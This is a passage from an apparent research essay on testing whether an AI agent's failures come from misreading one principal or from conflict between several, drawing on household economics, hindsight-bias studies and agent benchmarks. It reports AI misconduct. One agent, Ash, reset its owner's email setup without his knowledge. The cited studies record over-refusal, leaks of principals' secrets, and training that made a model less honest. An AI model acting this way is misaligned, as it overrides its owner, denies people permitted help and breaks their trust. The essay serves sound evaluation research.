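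The pooling studies directly tested the claim that it makes no difference who receives the money. A failure of pooling doesn't contradict a different claim, that a couple's choices at any given time fit one set of preferences. Many economists took the first to be the core claim. Browning, Chiappori and Lechene used the second as their definition and acknowledged that it was controversial. Browning and Chiappori don't seem to have settled on it, because their 2010 textbook with Weiss calls pooling a necessary condition for a unitary model.

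A couple can also pass both tests while disagreeing bitterly. Suppose Nina and Paul would each spend an extra pound on the same things. Moving a pound from one to the other then doesn't change what the couple buys, but it greatly affects who consumes it.

### What carries over to AI systems

The most useful idea for AI systems is to change how much weight each person's preferences get while holding the preferences fixed. This should be easier with an office assistant than with a marriage, because researchers can write down what Ruth and Omar each want, keep that wording identical, and change only who has authority over the meeting. They would also have to check that the assistant registered the change, since the cash experiment shows that an apparent transfer of power may shift very little actual power.

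A change in the bookings still wouldn't settle the dispute, because a defender of the single-principal account could say, as in the second row of the table, that the firm is the one principal and wants its assistant to defer to whoever is in charge.

A second distribution factor makes this defence harder. In the collective model with two people, every distribution factor works through the same weight, so small changes in any of them must alter behaviour in the same proportions. Suppose a note that Omar has been promoted leads the assistant to book 6 more early meetings and 4 fewer late ones. If a rule giving his calendar priority leads to 9 more early meetings, it should also lead to 6 fewer late ones. A single principal whose wishes depended on both the promotion and the rule could produce these numbers or many others. The match would therefore favour the multi-principal account, because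 that account allows only this ratio.

Chiappori, Fortin and Lacroix ran this kind of test on American couples in 2002. They used divorce laws and the local ratio of men to women as the two factors, and measured how they affected each partner's working hours. The effects were consistent with the proportions that the collective model requires. Single people didn't show the same effects, which suggests that the two factors weren't simply changing how much men and women wanted to work. With only one factor and no price changes, the test could not have rejected the general collective model.

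The symmetry test has no obvious counterpart for AI systems. An assistant that books meetings doesn't pay for them from a budget, so researchers can't raise the price of a Thursday meeting and compensate Ruth for the increase. They can offer the assistant different sets of free hours, but its choices would then resemble the lunch orders, which researchers can explain by imagining enough colleagues.

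The other difference is that Nina and Paul do their own shopping, while Ruth and Omar rely on an assistant that can make mistakes. The collective model assumes that nobody misses a joint improvement, but an assistant can miss one, as Ash did when it reset its email. If an assistant's choices don't fit one person's preferences, it may be following two people's wishes or making mistakes.

Running the same assistant for one person would show how often it errs when there is no one else to disagree. But Yang and colleagues' scheduling experiment suggests this control isn't enough, because the models did worse with several people even when some time suited everyone. An AI test therefore also needs a group whose members all want the same thing. If the assistant does badly with that group too, the trouble comes from handling several people, not from conflict between them.

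## Tests on a finished incident

Researchers can change the weights only if the assistant is still running and people agree to take part. After a failure, an investigator has a log, a list of damage and a few people's opinions. The investigator can still ask each party separately which option they would have preferred, and check whether the system could have done something that suited everyone better.

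### Asking each party separately

In the office case, separate questioning would take four steps:

1. List the parties and the options the assistant had, including the one it took.
2. Write one description of the facts, including Ruth's mornings and Omar's pickup, and give it to both of them.
3. Have Ruth and Omar each rank the options alone, without seeing the other's answers, and let them mark ties.
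4. Repeat the questions a few weeks later to find out which answers last.

Suppose the options are Thursday at five, Wednesday at nine and Friday at noon, and Ruth and Omar now have the same facts. The single-principal account predicts that they will both rank the same alternative above Thursday. The multi-principal account predicts that Ruth will still rank Thursday first and Omar will still rank another option above it.

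The result could also be mixed. Friday might be the only day Ruth prefers to Thursday, and Wednesday the only day Omar prefers to Thursday. The assistant would then have misread Ruth, but it would have faced a conflict even if it had read her correctly.

Ruth and Omar should answer separately because either might give way out of politeness, or dig in, after seeing what the other wrote. Each should also answer only for themselves. *Social perception in negotiation* (Thompson and Hastie, 1990) found that many negotiators didn't realise when their interests were completely compatible with the other side's. Omar's claim that Ruth insisted on a late meeting is therefore weak evidence that she did.

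Whichever side loses can still try to explain the result away, unless the investigator has closed off the usual escapes.

| Result | How the losing side could escape | What to fix beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Both prefer Wednesday | Add a party, such as a sales team that needed Ruth on Wednesday morning | The list of parties |
| Both prefer Wednesday | Say that Ruth agreed only to keep the peace | Private answers, and a rule for when to doubt them |
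| Ruth keeps Thursday, Omar keeps Wednesday | Say that Ruth would change her mind if she knew one more fact | The description of the facts, after both sides have added whatever they think matters |
| Ruth keeps Thursday, Omar keeps Wednesday | Say that she needs longer to think | The date of the last questions |
| Either | Say that the best option was missing from the list | The list of options |

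### How far hindsight distorts the answers

By the time anyone questions the parties, they know how the incident ended. Hindsight bias is the belief that an event was more predictable than it seemed beforehand. *Hindsight Bias* (2012) gives the example of a voter who put Barack Obama's chances at 60% in August 2008 and, after he won, remembered putting them at 80% or higher.

Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, tested how hindsight affects judgements of blame, using 76 Stanford students. Some listened to a planning hearing about whether a city should pay someone to operate a drawbridge in winter, in case ice and debris collected under it and caused a flood. Others heard the same evidence as a trial, after the city had decided not to hire an operator and a flood had damaged a bakery. The judge told them to hold the city liable only if a flood had been likely enough to justify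 the expense. According to Temple Law's *When a Jury Easily Predicts the Past*, 24% of the students at the hearing wanted to hire the operator, while 56.9% of those at the trial thought the city should have. The judge also warned some of the trial students about hindsight and asked them to consider other ways things could have gone, but this made no significant difference.

If two parties independently answered as these students did, hindsight would raise the chance that both favoured the precaution from about 6% to 32%. Hindsight can therefore produce agreement that looks like evidence of a misunderstanding.

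The average effect across studies is smaller than in the drawbridge experiment. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 95 studies and found a mean difference of 0.39 standard deviations. At that size, someone who knows the outcome will rate it as more likely than someone who doesn't about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no bias. *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991), an earlier review of 122 studies, reported a correlation of 0.17, which is nearly the same effect on a different scale.

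Outcome bias is a separate and possibly larger problem. People judge a decision more harshly when it turned out badly, even if they know the odds. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, asked 692 people to rate a decision to go ahead with a heart operation that kills 8% of patients. The descriptions were the same except for who made the decision and whether the operation succeeded. Ratings were 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations higher when it had succeeded. The gap was still 0.64 among people who said outcomes shouldn't count.

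Asking Ruth to rank the options instead of grading what the assistant did may help, but it is unlikely to remove the bias. In the heart experiment, the outcome also affected whether people thought most others would have chosen the operation.

Experts also seem prone to hindsight bias. Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight* describes a study in which professional judges who knew about a harm overestimated how well they would have foreseen it, and were more likely to find negligence.

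It is reasonable to let the outcome have some influence on how we judge a decision, because, as *Hindsight Evidence* (Columbia Law Review) points out, an outcome can be evidence about the decision's quality. If an agent deletes the wrong folder, it probably didn't check which folder it had. But this doesn't excuse the participants in Baron and Hershey's original outcome-bias experiments (*Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, 1988), because they understood that they had all the relevant information the decision-maker had.

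An investigator can reduce the problem by describing what was true when the system acted, such as Omar's pickup, and leaving out what happened afterwards. A message Ruth sent before the meeting is also better evidence than her memory of what she wanted. In *Older and younger adults’ hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, people's memories of what they had expected shifted towards what happened. The same people rated the outcomes as less foreseeable afterwards than they had before, so hindsight doesn't always push judgements the same way.

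The order of the questions matters too. *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias* asked people to judge how likely an outcome was, both with hindsight and as if they didn't know it. Two weeks later, those who had answered the hindsight question last gave the actual outcome an average probability of 63%, against 54% for those who had answered it first. Ruth's first session should therefore end by asking what she would have wanted on the day the assistant made the booking.

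The best check is to ask people who don't know the outcome, like the students at the planning hearing. Fifty other managers could rank the three meeting times using only what was true on the day of the booking. Their answers would show what managers like Ruth tend to want, but Ruth may be unusual. Still, if 45 of them choose Thursday and Ruth now says she would obviously have chosen Wednesday, there is reason to doubt her.

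### Answers meant to influence the result

Parties may also say what suits them. A company in trouble has a reason to claim that it would have wanted the safer option all along, which makes the incident look like a misunderstanding. Someone who wants compensation has a reason to say that they would have accepted only their first choice, which makes it look like a conflict.

There seems to be no good estimate of how common such answers are after AI incidents. Thompson and Hastie's negotiators made honest mistakes about each other, which is a different problem. We can still work out how much dishonesty the test could tolerate. Suppose every letting agency that would have wanted the next-day plumber says so, and a fraction $s$ of the others falsely say the same. The claim then favours a misunderstanding by a ratio of $1/s$. If $s$ is 0.1, the ratio is 10, which is strong evidence, but if $s$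 is 0.8, the ratio is 1.25, which is nearly worthless.

An answer that goes against the agency's interests is more useful, because few agencies would falsely tell an investigator that, to save money, they would have left Joan without heating for nine days.

The investigator can discourage false answers by asking each party to act on what it says. If the agency says it would have wanted the next-day plumber, it can put that rule into the assistant's instructions now and pay for the plumbers. Each answer should bind only the party who gives it, because if Joan's ranking set the agency's policy, she would have a reason to exaggerate how much she minded the wait. Both sides should agree beforehand how much weight to give an answer that nobody has backed with money or a change in behaviour.

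### Looking for an action that was better for everyone

Questioning people separately shows what they wanted, but not whether the system could have provided it. The joint-improvement test is whether some available action would have been better for every party than the one taken.

Suppose Leila asks her assistant to have some gravel delivered. The lorry tips the gravel in the lane at seven in the morning, which wakes her neighbour Tom and means Leila has to wheel it home. Leila is the user and Tom is an outsider. The assistant had two other options.

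| Delivery | Value to Leila | Value to Tom |
|---|---|---|
| In the lane at seven (the action taken) | 3 | 2 |
| On Leila's drive at ten | 5 | 4 |
| Across Tom's lawn to Leila's back garden | 6 | 1 |

In a pure trade-off, the system gives one party less so that another can have more. That can't explain the delivery in the lane, because the drive at ten was better for both. If $w_L$ and $w_T$ are the weights on Leila's and Tom's wishes, the drive beats the lane by

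$$(5w_L + 4w_T) - (3w_L + 2w_T) = 2(w_L + w_T),$$

which is positive for any positive weights. So no view about whose wishes matter more would have led to the lane. The test also doesn't require anyone to compare Leila's happiness with Tom's, since it only compares her 5 with her own 3 and his 4 with his own 2.

If the lawn had been the only alternative, choosing the lane would have been a trade-off that left Leila worse off by 3 and Tom better off by 1. A weighted sum would then favour the lane only if Tom's wishes counted more than three times as much as hers. A defender of the single-principal account could say that the assistant simply failed Leila, who wanted the gravel in her back garden, but driving across the lawn would have met her objection by giving Tom a stronger one.

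With all three options available, the single-principal account explains the failure better. Leila would still like the lawn route best and Tom would still like the drive best, but their disagreement doesn't explain why the gravel ended up in the lane.

The losing side can escape this test by changing the list of parties or the list of options. Each added party might have preferred the action taken. If every party has a 90% chance of preferring the alternative, independently of the others, two parties will both prefer it 81% of the time, but ten will all prefer it only 35% of the time. A defender of the multi-principal account could therefore add the haulage firm, which likes to start at seven. A defender of the single-principal account can usually think of another option, which raises the chance that at least one suits everyone.

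So the investigator has to fix both lists and a rule about what counts as available. A reasonable rule counts an action as available if the assistant had the tools, permission and budget for it, and could have found it using the information it had. Otherwise one side can reject the ten o'clock lorry as too expensive, and the other can suggest a crane. The values should come from the separate rankings or from records such as repair bills, and each side should be able to challenge them before seeing what they imply.

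### Who controlled the decision

Everyone can also end up worse off even when no one has misread anyone. In the example of the two companies, each AI served its board perfectly by choosing to operate fast, yet both boards would have done better if both companies had been careful. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and the joint-improvement test alone would wrongly suggest a misunderstanding.

To tell these cases apart, the investigator needs to know who controlled the decision. Leila's assistant could have booked the ten o'clock lorry by itself, but neither company's AI could have produced the careful outcome alone. Records of permissions and approvals usually show whether one system could have chosen the better action without anyone else's agreement.

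The hardest case is one in which several parties controlled the decision and could have made a deal. The Association of MBAs notes that negotiations can fail because someone prefers no deal, or because the parties can't reach one that would have benefited them. People often miss such deals even when no AI is involved. *Lose-lose agreements in interdependent decision making* (Thompson and Hrebec, 1996) reviews 32 experiments on people who settled for less than they could have had because they failed to act on shared interests.

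| Was there a joint improvement? | Who could have chosen it? | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | One system acting alone | A misunderstanding or another mistake by that system |
| Yes | Only several parties together, with no way to make a binding deal | A conflict, in which each did what was best for itself |
| Yes | Several parties who could have made a deal | Unclear until the investigator knows why they didn't |
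| No | Nobody | A trade-off, if the parties' rankings stay opposed |

### Both tests on the email reset

The agent Ash wiped its own email set-up to protect an outsider's password. The incident is a good case for both tests because Shapira and colleagues published the conversation. Before acting, Ash listed some of its options. It could reset the whole account, which it warned would delete every email. It could also stop acknowledging the message, try again to use a browser, or ask Natalie to delete the copy in her own sent folder. Ash thought the last option was probably the cleanest, but a minute later Natalie asked for the reset.

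This is some evidence of Natalie's ranking, but when she answered, she didn't know that the email would survive the reset on the provider's website. Ash also didn't suggest that she change the password.

| Question | What is on record | What an investigator would have to collect |
|---|---|---|
| Did Chris, the owner, object to the reset? | Yes. He complained and reinstalled the email by hand | Nothing more |
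| Would Chris have let Ash keep an outsider's secret? | No answer | His ranking of the options |
| Did Natalie prefer the reset to Ash's other suggestions? | Yes, on the information she had | Her ranking once she knows the reset would leave the email in the mailbox |
| Would Natalie have changed her password instead? | No answer | Her answer, or answers from people with real passwords at stake |
| Who controlled the reset? | Ash ran it with Natalie's approval and without Chris's knowledge | Nothing more |

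The record alone gives a partial result on joint improvement. Doing nothing would have been better for Chris than the reset and apparently no worse for Natalie, since her email stayed in the mailbox anyway. But Ash seems to have believed that the reset would delete her email, and on that belief the choice was a trade-off between Natalie's secret and Chris's email. The investigator therefore has to decide beforehand whether to judge the options by the effects they would actually have had or by what Ash could have known.

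Deleting the one message through a browser would have given Natalie what she asked for and left Chris's email working. It is doubtful that this option was available. Ash called its browser tool unreliable, and earlier attempts to log in to the email provider with it had failed.

A new password avoids both difficulties, because Ash could have suggested it without anyone's permission and it would have protected Natalie whether or not the reset worked. So the verdict still depends on whether she would have accepted one. If so, the missed improvement suggests a misunderstanding rather than a prisoner's dilemma, because Ash alone decided whether to run the reset.

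Natalie's answer would now be poor evidence, since her password was fictional and the suggestion to change it comes from a paper on which she is lead author. Better evidence would come from asking people who really have sent a password to the wrong mailbox, without telling them about Ash, whether they would rather change it or have the mailbox's owner lose the use of their email. Nobody has asked them, but most would probably change the password, since it takes a few minutes.

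## Tests by experiment and over time

Asking people about a finished incident relies on their memories and their judgments about options that nobody tried. If the assistant is still running, researchers can rerun the case with one change and record who objects. They can change what the assistant knows about a principal's wishes, whose instructions rank higher, or which model it runs on.

### Supplying the intent

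The supplied-intent test gives the assistant a full and accurate statement of one principal's considered intent, so that missing information about her can no longer explain a failure. In the office case it would take four steps:

1. Ruth learns the relevant facts, including Omar's pickup, and writes down alone how she wants the assistant to book meetings.
2. A stranger uses only her statement to predict which of twenty sample bookings she would accept. If the predictions are poor, she revises it.
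3. The assistant handles 100 meeting requests twice, once with its old instructions and once with the statement.
4. Everyone affected sees each booking and its alternatives, and says whether they object.

The single-principal account predicts that the objections will mostly disappear, including Omar's, because the assistant had been leaving out things that Ruth cares about. The multi-principal account predicts that Ruth will stop objecting and her colleagues won't. They may even object more, because the assistant now serves her better at their expense. With invented numbers, the results might look like this:

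| Bookings that draw an objection, out of 100 | From Ruth | From colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Old instructions | 12 | 24 |
| With the statement, if the assistant had misread Ruth | 1 | 3 |
| With the statement, if their wishes conflict | 1 | 30 |
| With the statement, if the assistant doesn't follow it | 11 | 23 |

In the last row, Ruth still isn't getting what she asked for. This is a single-principal failure in the step where the system turns goals into actions, but it doesn't show why her colleagues object.

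*Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) tested 17 open-weight models that negotiated refunds, bills and sales for a simulated principal. Their instructions gave the worst terms the principal would accept, the terms they could accept without asking, and any documents they needed permission to share. To succeed, a model had to reach the right outcome without breaking the principal's limit, exceeding its authority or revealing secrets. The models' success rates ranged from 6% to 75%, and 48% of their agreements broke at least one of these duties.

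A simple program with hand-written rules succeeded in 92% of cases. Liu wrote it knowing how the scenarios worked, which gave it an advantage over the models, but its success shows that most of the models' failures came neither from missing instructions nor from an unavoidable conflict. A common mistake was telling the other side the principal's limit, which the worst model did in 80% of its negotiations. When Liu added a sentence revealing the limit to the program's messages, its average gain fell from 70% of the best possible to zero, because the scripted opponent then offered exactly the limit and would not change its offer.

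That opponent can't object to a bad deal, so the experiment doesn't show where complaints go once a model follows its instructions. It does show that researchers must check whether the assistant followed the statement before interpreting the complaints.

| Result | How the losing side could escape | What to fix beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Colleagues still object | Say that Ruth's statement left out something she cares about | The check on sample bookings, and a date after which nobody can add to the statement |
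| Objections disappear | Say that the statement was already a compromise with Omar | Ruth writes it alone, and nobody else edits it |
| Objections disappear | Say that somebody who lost out was never asked | The list of parties |
| Either | Say that the assistant ignored the statement | The share of bookings that must match the statement for the result to count |

Ruth may well write that nobody should miss a school pickup for a budget meeting. If she writes this unprompted and the objections stop, that supports the single-principal account. If she writes it because Omar asked her to, the statement records the result of a negotiation.

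The list of parties should include people who don't use the assistant. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026) describes these "non-users", whom an assistant can affect through information it holds about them, sensors in a shared space, or its outputs and actions. The person who collected Omar's daughter that Thursday is a non-user.

### Shifting the authority

Economists tested households by looking for changes that shifted power between partners without changing what either wanted. Researchers can make such a change directly in an assistant's instructions:

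1. They write down what Ruth and Omar each want, and keep the facts and the wording the same in every run.
2. In half the runs they tell the assistant that Ruth's instructions take priority, and in the other half that Omar's do.
3. They check that the assistant follows the stated priority.
4. They show Ruth and Omar each booking and its alternatives, without revealing who had priority, and ask whether they object.

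Both accounts predict that the bookings will change. In the multi-principal account, a higher rank gives a person's wishes more weight. In the single-principal account, the firm may want its assistant to defer to whoever is in charge. A changed booking therefore favours neither account, so researchers have to look at the objections.

In the earlier example, Thursday is worth 10 to Ruth and 2 to Omar, and Wednesday is worth 4 to Ruth and 9 to Omar. If Ruth has priority, the assistant books Thursday and only Omar objects. If Omar has priority, it books Wednesday and only Ruth objects, so the number of objections is the same.

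Suppose the assistant has misjudged Ruth's preferences, and Thursday is worth only 3 to her once she knows about the pickup. With Ruth in charge, it still books Thursday, and both object. With Omar in charge, it books Wednesday, which both prefer, so neither objects.

| With Ruth in charge | With Omar in charge | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Omar objects | Ruth objects | A conflict |
| Both object | Nobody objects | A misreading of Ruth |
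| Both object | Both object | A mistake unrelated to authority |

It is hard to change only authority in an experiment. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, gave 14 open-weight models incompatible instructions. When two instructions shared a message, the models that followed either one chose the first 72% to 95% of the time. When each instruction had its own message, the share fell to 23% to 63%. So if Ruth's wishes always come first in a single message, models may follow them whatever her rank.

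In tasks that involved using tools or writing files, a policy took precedence less often when it was in the system prompt, the usual place to give an instruction authority, than when the same words were in a labelled user message. This was true of every model tested. Stating the ranking outright doesn't fully work either. For each model, the data ruled out the possibility that even a two-level ranking held in 95% of usable replies.

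*How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) has a useful design. It measures how often a model follows one of two incompatible instructions when that instruction is in the system prompt and the other comes from the user, and how often it follows the same instruction when both come from the user. Across 41 pairs of instructions, the difference was 45 percentage points for Gemma-4-31B and 20 for gpt-oss-20b. If the two instructions share a message only in the comparison runs, some of that difference could come from the layout. A safer test would keep the layout identical and change only a sentence that states the ranking.

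Job titles can also interfere. Yang and colleagues ran 368 cases in which the person with the most junior title, often an intern, had the highest authority. Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out instructions correctly in 63.6% of these cases, compared with 70.3% when title and authority matched. Three other models each performed about the same in both conditions.

Researchers also can't wait for complaints, because the people who lose out may never learn that there was a choice. Laddha and colleagues searched for phrases that flagged or hedged a conflict and found them in at most 2.92% of replies to conflicting pairs. In *Silent Arbitration* (2026), five small and mid-sized models often recognised that two instructions were incompatible when asked directly, but rarely mentioned it while doing the task. Some of their apparent compromises still favoured one side. Ruth and Omar therefore need to see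 the alternatives before they answer.

Cases with one party are the control. Suppose Ruth objects to 8 in 100 bookings when nobody else is involved. When Omar also takes part, 31 in 100 bookings draw an objection if Ruth has priority, and 30 do if Omar has priority. The assistant's ordinary mistakes would then leave about 22 or 23 of those objections unexplained. If who objects also depends on who has priority, conflict is the likely explanation. This test also needs the control group of people who want the same thing.

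A one-party control can mislead in either direction. In a task about protecting confidential information, Yang and colleagues reran conversations with fewer people and found that the presence of others had made GPT-5.2 more guarded with everyone. When it was alone with someone trying to extract the information, it leaked some in 32% of conversations, compared with none when authorised users were also present. But it served authorised users far better when they were alone, scoring 99.5 out of 100 instead of 60.3.

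| Result | How the losing side could escape | What to fix beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Only the objector changes | Say that the firm wanted this ranking, so the loser's objection isn't a failure | That any party's objection counts if it comes with reasons |
| The number of objections falls | Say that Ruth gave way because Omar outranked her | Private answers from people who don't know who had priority |
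| Either | Say that something other than authority changed | The wording, order, labels and job titles |
| Either | Say that the assistant ignored the new ranking | How often it must follow the ranking for the result to count |

### Watching successive models

If most failures are misreadings, they should become rare as models get better at working out what people want. If many are conflicts, the failure rate should stop falling at some level above zero. The successive-models test has four steps:

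1. Researchers collect cases, record what each party wants, and keep the cases unpublished.
2. When a new model comes out, they ask it to predict each party's choices, which measures how well it reads intent.
3. They run the model on the cases and count objections from every party.
4. After an agreed number of models, they compare the objections with the prediction errors.

Let $e$ be the share of cases in which a model misreads somebody badly enough to cause an objection, and $c$ the share in which the parties' wishes conflict however well it understands them. If the two are independent, the share of cases with an objection is

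$$F = c + (1-c)\,e.$$

Suppose each new model halves $e$.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases misread | 40% | 20% | 10% | 5% |
| Cases with an objection, if none are conflicts | 40% | 20% | 10% | 5% |
| Cases with an objection, if 20% are conflicts | 52% | 36% | 28% | 24% |

Objections fall quickly in both rows at first, so early progress supports neither account. If $e$ keeps shrinking by the same proportion, three successive failure rates are enough to calculate the floor:

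$$c = \frac{F_1F_3 - F_2^2}{F_1 + F_3 - 2F_2}.$$

For 52%, 36% and 28%, this gives a floor of 20%. But small errors in the rates can change the result a lot. A third rate of 26% would give a floor of 9%, and a third rate of 30% would give 26%. With 108 independent cases, a rate near 28% has a standard error of about 4 percentage points. Reducing that to 1 point would take about 2,000 cases.

In the scheduling task that Yang and colleagues used, GPT-5.1 failed 46.5% of the time, GPT-5.2 40.3%, GPT-5.4 35.6% and GPT-5.6-Sol 31.5%. The formula gives a floor of 21% from the first three models and 3% from the last three. The 21% floor must be wrong as a measure of conflict, because nearly all of the cases had a time that suited everyone. Someone who had results only up to GPT-5.4 could have mistaken slow progress for conflict.

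A later release date is also a poor proxy for how well a model reads intent. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Loyal Agents*, trained a small model on school mathematics. The model got better at mathematics but worse at representing a user, both when it had to make progress without revealing the user's secrets and when someone tried to manipulate its advice.

| Result | How the losing side could escape | What to fix beforehand |
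|---|---|---|
| Failures stop falling | Say that the next model will understand people better | The prediction accuracy at which misreading is no longer an excuse |
| Failures keep falling | Say that the floor is lower down | The level that would count as a floor, and the number of models |
| Failures keep falling | Say that newer models had seen the cases in training | Unpublished cases |
| Failures keep falling | Say that newer models had options the older ones lacked | The list of available actions |

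### A trade-off in PrincipalBench

*Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) makes the most direct claim that models have reached such a floor. Its benchmark, PrincipalBench, has an AI agent represent a principal in conversation with another party, played by a second AI model. In one case, the agent sells a car for an owner who is asking $15,000 but would take $12,000, and who doesn't want the buyer to know the lower figure or that she is keen to sell. The agent can fail by leaking what the principal wants kept private, giving way under pressure, or refusing something harmless. In another case, a baker wants a sourdough recipe passed on to a colleague, and the agent can fail only by being unhelpful.

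Li and Shi tested 13 models on 36 cases, each under three sets of instructions, and repeated these 108 runs per model five times. The harm rate is the share of runs in which an AI judge found at least one of several faults, including over-refusal. They checked separately for leaks.

| Models | Harm rate | Average over-refusal | Average leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine models, including Claude Opus and Gemini-3-flash | 5.5% to 19.5% | 14% | 12% |
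| GLM-4.6 | 46.0% | Not given | Not given |
| GPT-5-mini, GPT-5 and Qwen3.5-27B | 53.6% to 75.3% | 67% | 3% |

The contrast grew on 24 new cases. The three cautious models refused too much in 82% of runs and leaked in 1%, while the selective group refused too much in 9% and leaked in 18%.

Li and Shi then tried to reduce both kinds of failure at once. A prompt with seven rules about loyalty kept the nine selective models' harm rates at or below 20%, but it didn't help the three cautious models and sometimes made them refuse more. They also trained a smaller Qwen model over five rounds to imitate a larger one that followed these rules. After the first round, the smaller model leaked in 13 of 108 runs and over-refused in 32. Those counts were 9 and 35 after the second round, and 19 and 32 after the fifth. Reinforcement learning made over-refusal worse, and quadrupling the training data raised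 the harm rate.

They conclude that the trade-off is a structural limit, and that prompting and training only move a model along it. They also cite Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic had trained the model's predecessor in business skills and in resisting adversarial agents, and found that this training had contributed to dishonesty. Without it, Opus 4.8 was more honest but easier to scam and worse at negotiating.

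A defender of the multi-principal account can read this as the minimum level of failure the account predicts. On that account, the seller and the buyer want opposite things from the agent, so whatever protects one frustrates the other, however the agent is trained.

The single-principal reading fits the measurements better, because both naming the seller's minimum and withholding the baker's recipe hurt the agent's own principal. Nobody in the recipe case wants the refusal. Making an agent more guarded reduces the first kind of failure but increases the second. An agent that could reliably tell which information its principal wanted to protect would avoid both.

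One of Li and Shi's experiments supports this. With the loyalty rules, the agent sometimes mistook its principal for the other party and refused to help, which happened in 9 of 12 runs designed to provoke the mistake. Adding a label that identified the reader, which the agent had lacked, cut the number of refusals to 3 of 12 without increasing leaks.

Newer results give some reason to doubt the claim of a limit. Huang and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model against an AI opponent that tried to infer the user's secrets from the model's replies. On PrincipalBench's 108 core runs, over-refusals fell from 45 to 12 and leaks from 13 to 11. Li and Shi's Qwen student started from a larger model but did worse than this on both measures after its first round of training. After its second round, however, it leaked in only 9 runs, and their Llama model leaked in only 7 after three rounds,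 though it over-refused in 15. Huang and colleagues' model refuses less than either of these but leaks more, so there is still a trade-off. They don't report results on the held-out cases, where Li and Shi's trained models did noticeably worse.

In the confidentiality task that Yang and colleagues used, the results suggest that a newer model can get better at protecting information with or without getting worse at serving authorised users. Claude Sonnet 5 protected information better than Sonnet 4.5 (91.1 against 77.3 out of 100) but served authorised users less well (84.1 against 97.5). GLM-5.3 improved on the earlier GLM-4.5-Air in both respects, from 89.1 to 98.1 on protection and from 88.3 to 92.9 on service.

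Later models would support the single-principal reading only if they brought leaks and over-refusals close to zero together, on cases they hadn't seen. The claim of a structural limit would be much stronger if both failures persisted in models that could correctly state what the principal wanted for every request. Researchers would also need to test the same models on ordinary requests that involve no counterparty. Li and Shi didn't do this, so the three cautious models may simply refuse a lot in general.

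Even that result wouldn't show a conflict between parties, because PrincipalBench doesn't count the buyer's objections. If it counted them, there would almost certainly be a floor, since some buyers will always resent not knowing the seller's minimum. Both sides would have to decide beforehand whether that objection is reasonable.

### Separating alignment from capability

A failure rate combines several causes that a better measurement could separate. Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024), in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, define four measures for situations in which several principals each send an AI agent to act for them:

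- Individual alignment is how similar an agent's preferences are to its own principal's.
- Individual capability is how much of what an agent could have achieved for itself, given what the others did, it actually achieved.
- Collective alignment is how similar the agents' preferences are to each other. The same measure applies to the principals.
- Collective capability is how well the agents cooperate where acting selfishly would leave them worse off.

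The same preferences can be written with different numbers, so the alignment measures first put everyone's on a common scale. Suppose Thursday, Wednesday and Friday are worth 6, 3 and 0 to Ruth, and her agent acts as if they were worth 6, 0 and 3. Subtracting each list's average and dividing the result by its vector length gives (0.71, 0, −0.71) and (0.71, −0.71, 0), which are a distance of 1 apart. Individual alignment is 1 minus half the distance, or 0.5 here, on a scale from 0 for opposite preferences to 1 for identical ones.

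The measures limit how much the principals can lose. If $\hat{w}_\star$ is the highest average value the principals could get and $\hat{w}$ is what they do get, then

$$\hat{w}_\star - \hat{w} \;\le\; \frac{4K}{n}\sum_i \hat{m}_i\,(1-IA_i) \;+\; r^*\Big[(w_0 - w_\epsilon) + (1-CC)(w_\star - w_0)\Big] + R.$$

- The sum covers misaligned agents. $IA_i$ is agent $i$'s individual alignment, $\hat{m}_i$ is the strength of its principal's preferences, and $n$ is the number of principals.
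- $w_0 - w_\epsilon$ covers agents' individual mistakes. It compares the worst stable result among agents that make no mistakes with the worst among agents as error-prone as these.
- $(1-CC)(w_\star - w_0)$ covers failures to cooperate, where $CC$ is collective capability and $w_\star$ is the agents' best possible average.
- $R$ covers agents that, taken together, give the principals different weights from the ones used to measure the loss. $K$ and $r^*$ convert between scales.

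Another result concerns the principals' wishes alone. Let $\hat{w}_+$ be the average they would get if each could have their favourite outcome at the same time. Then

$$\hat{w}_+ - \hat{w}_\star \;\le\; \frac{K\sum_i \hat{m}_i}{n}\,(1-\widehat{CA}),$$

where $\widehat{CA}$ is the collective alignment between the principals. If they all want the same thing, the gap is zero.

The example of the two companies that could operate carefully or fast shows how this divides up a loss. Each board's favourite outcome is worth 4 to it, so the ideal average is 4. The best average they can reach is 3, when both are careful. With perfectly loyal and competent AIs that don't cooperate, the average is 1. Of the 3 missing points, 2 come from the failure to cooperate and 1 from the boards wanting incompatible things. No improvement in the AIs could recover that last point, so it directly measures the floor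 that the successive-models test is meant to detect.

| Test | What the measures could score | What they would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Asking each party separately | Collective alignment between the principals | They need to know how strongly people prefer each option, which a ranking doesn't show |
| Joint improvement | How far the result fell short of the best average | A higher average can leave one party worse off |
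| Supplied intent | Individual alignment and capability, before and after the statement | Objections from people who have no agent |
| Shifted authority | Nothing directly | Each agent serves one principal, so there is no ranking to change |
| Successive models | All four measures, for each new set of agents | Failures in assistants that several people share |

Sourbut and colleagues also used randomly generated games to test how well they could estimate the measures from limited data. Alignment was much easier to estimate than capability. To judge capability, researchers need to know what the agents could have achieved. They also need to observe the agents acting both alone and together, and incident logs rarely include both.

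The measures would suit an office in which Ruth and Omar each had their own assistant and the assistants negotiated over the calendar. They don't yet cover one assistant that serves both people, because the model has exactly one agent for each principal. Sourbut and colleagues leave other arrangements to future work.

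## Agreeing on the tests before the results

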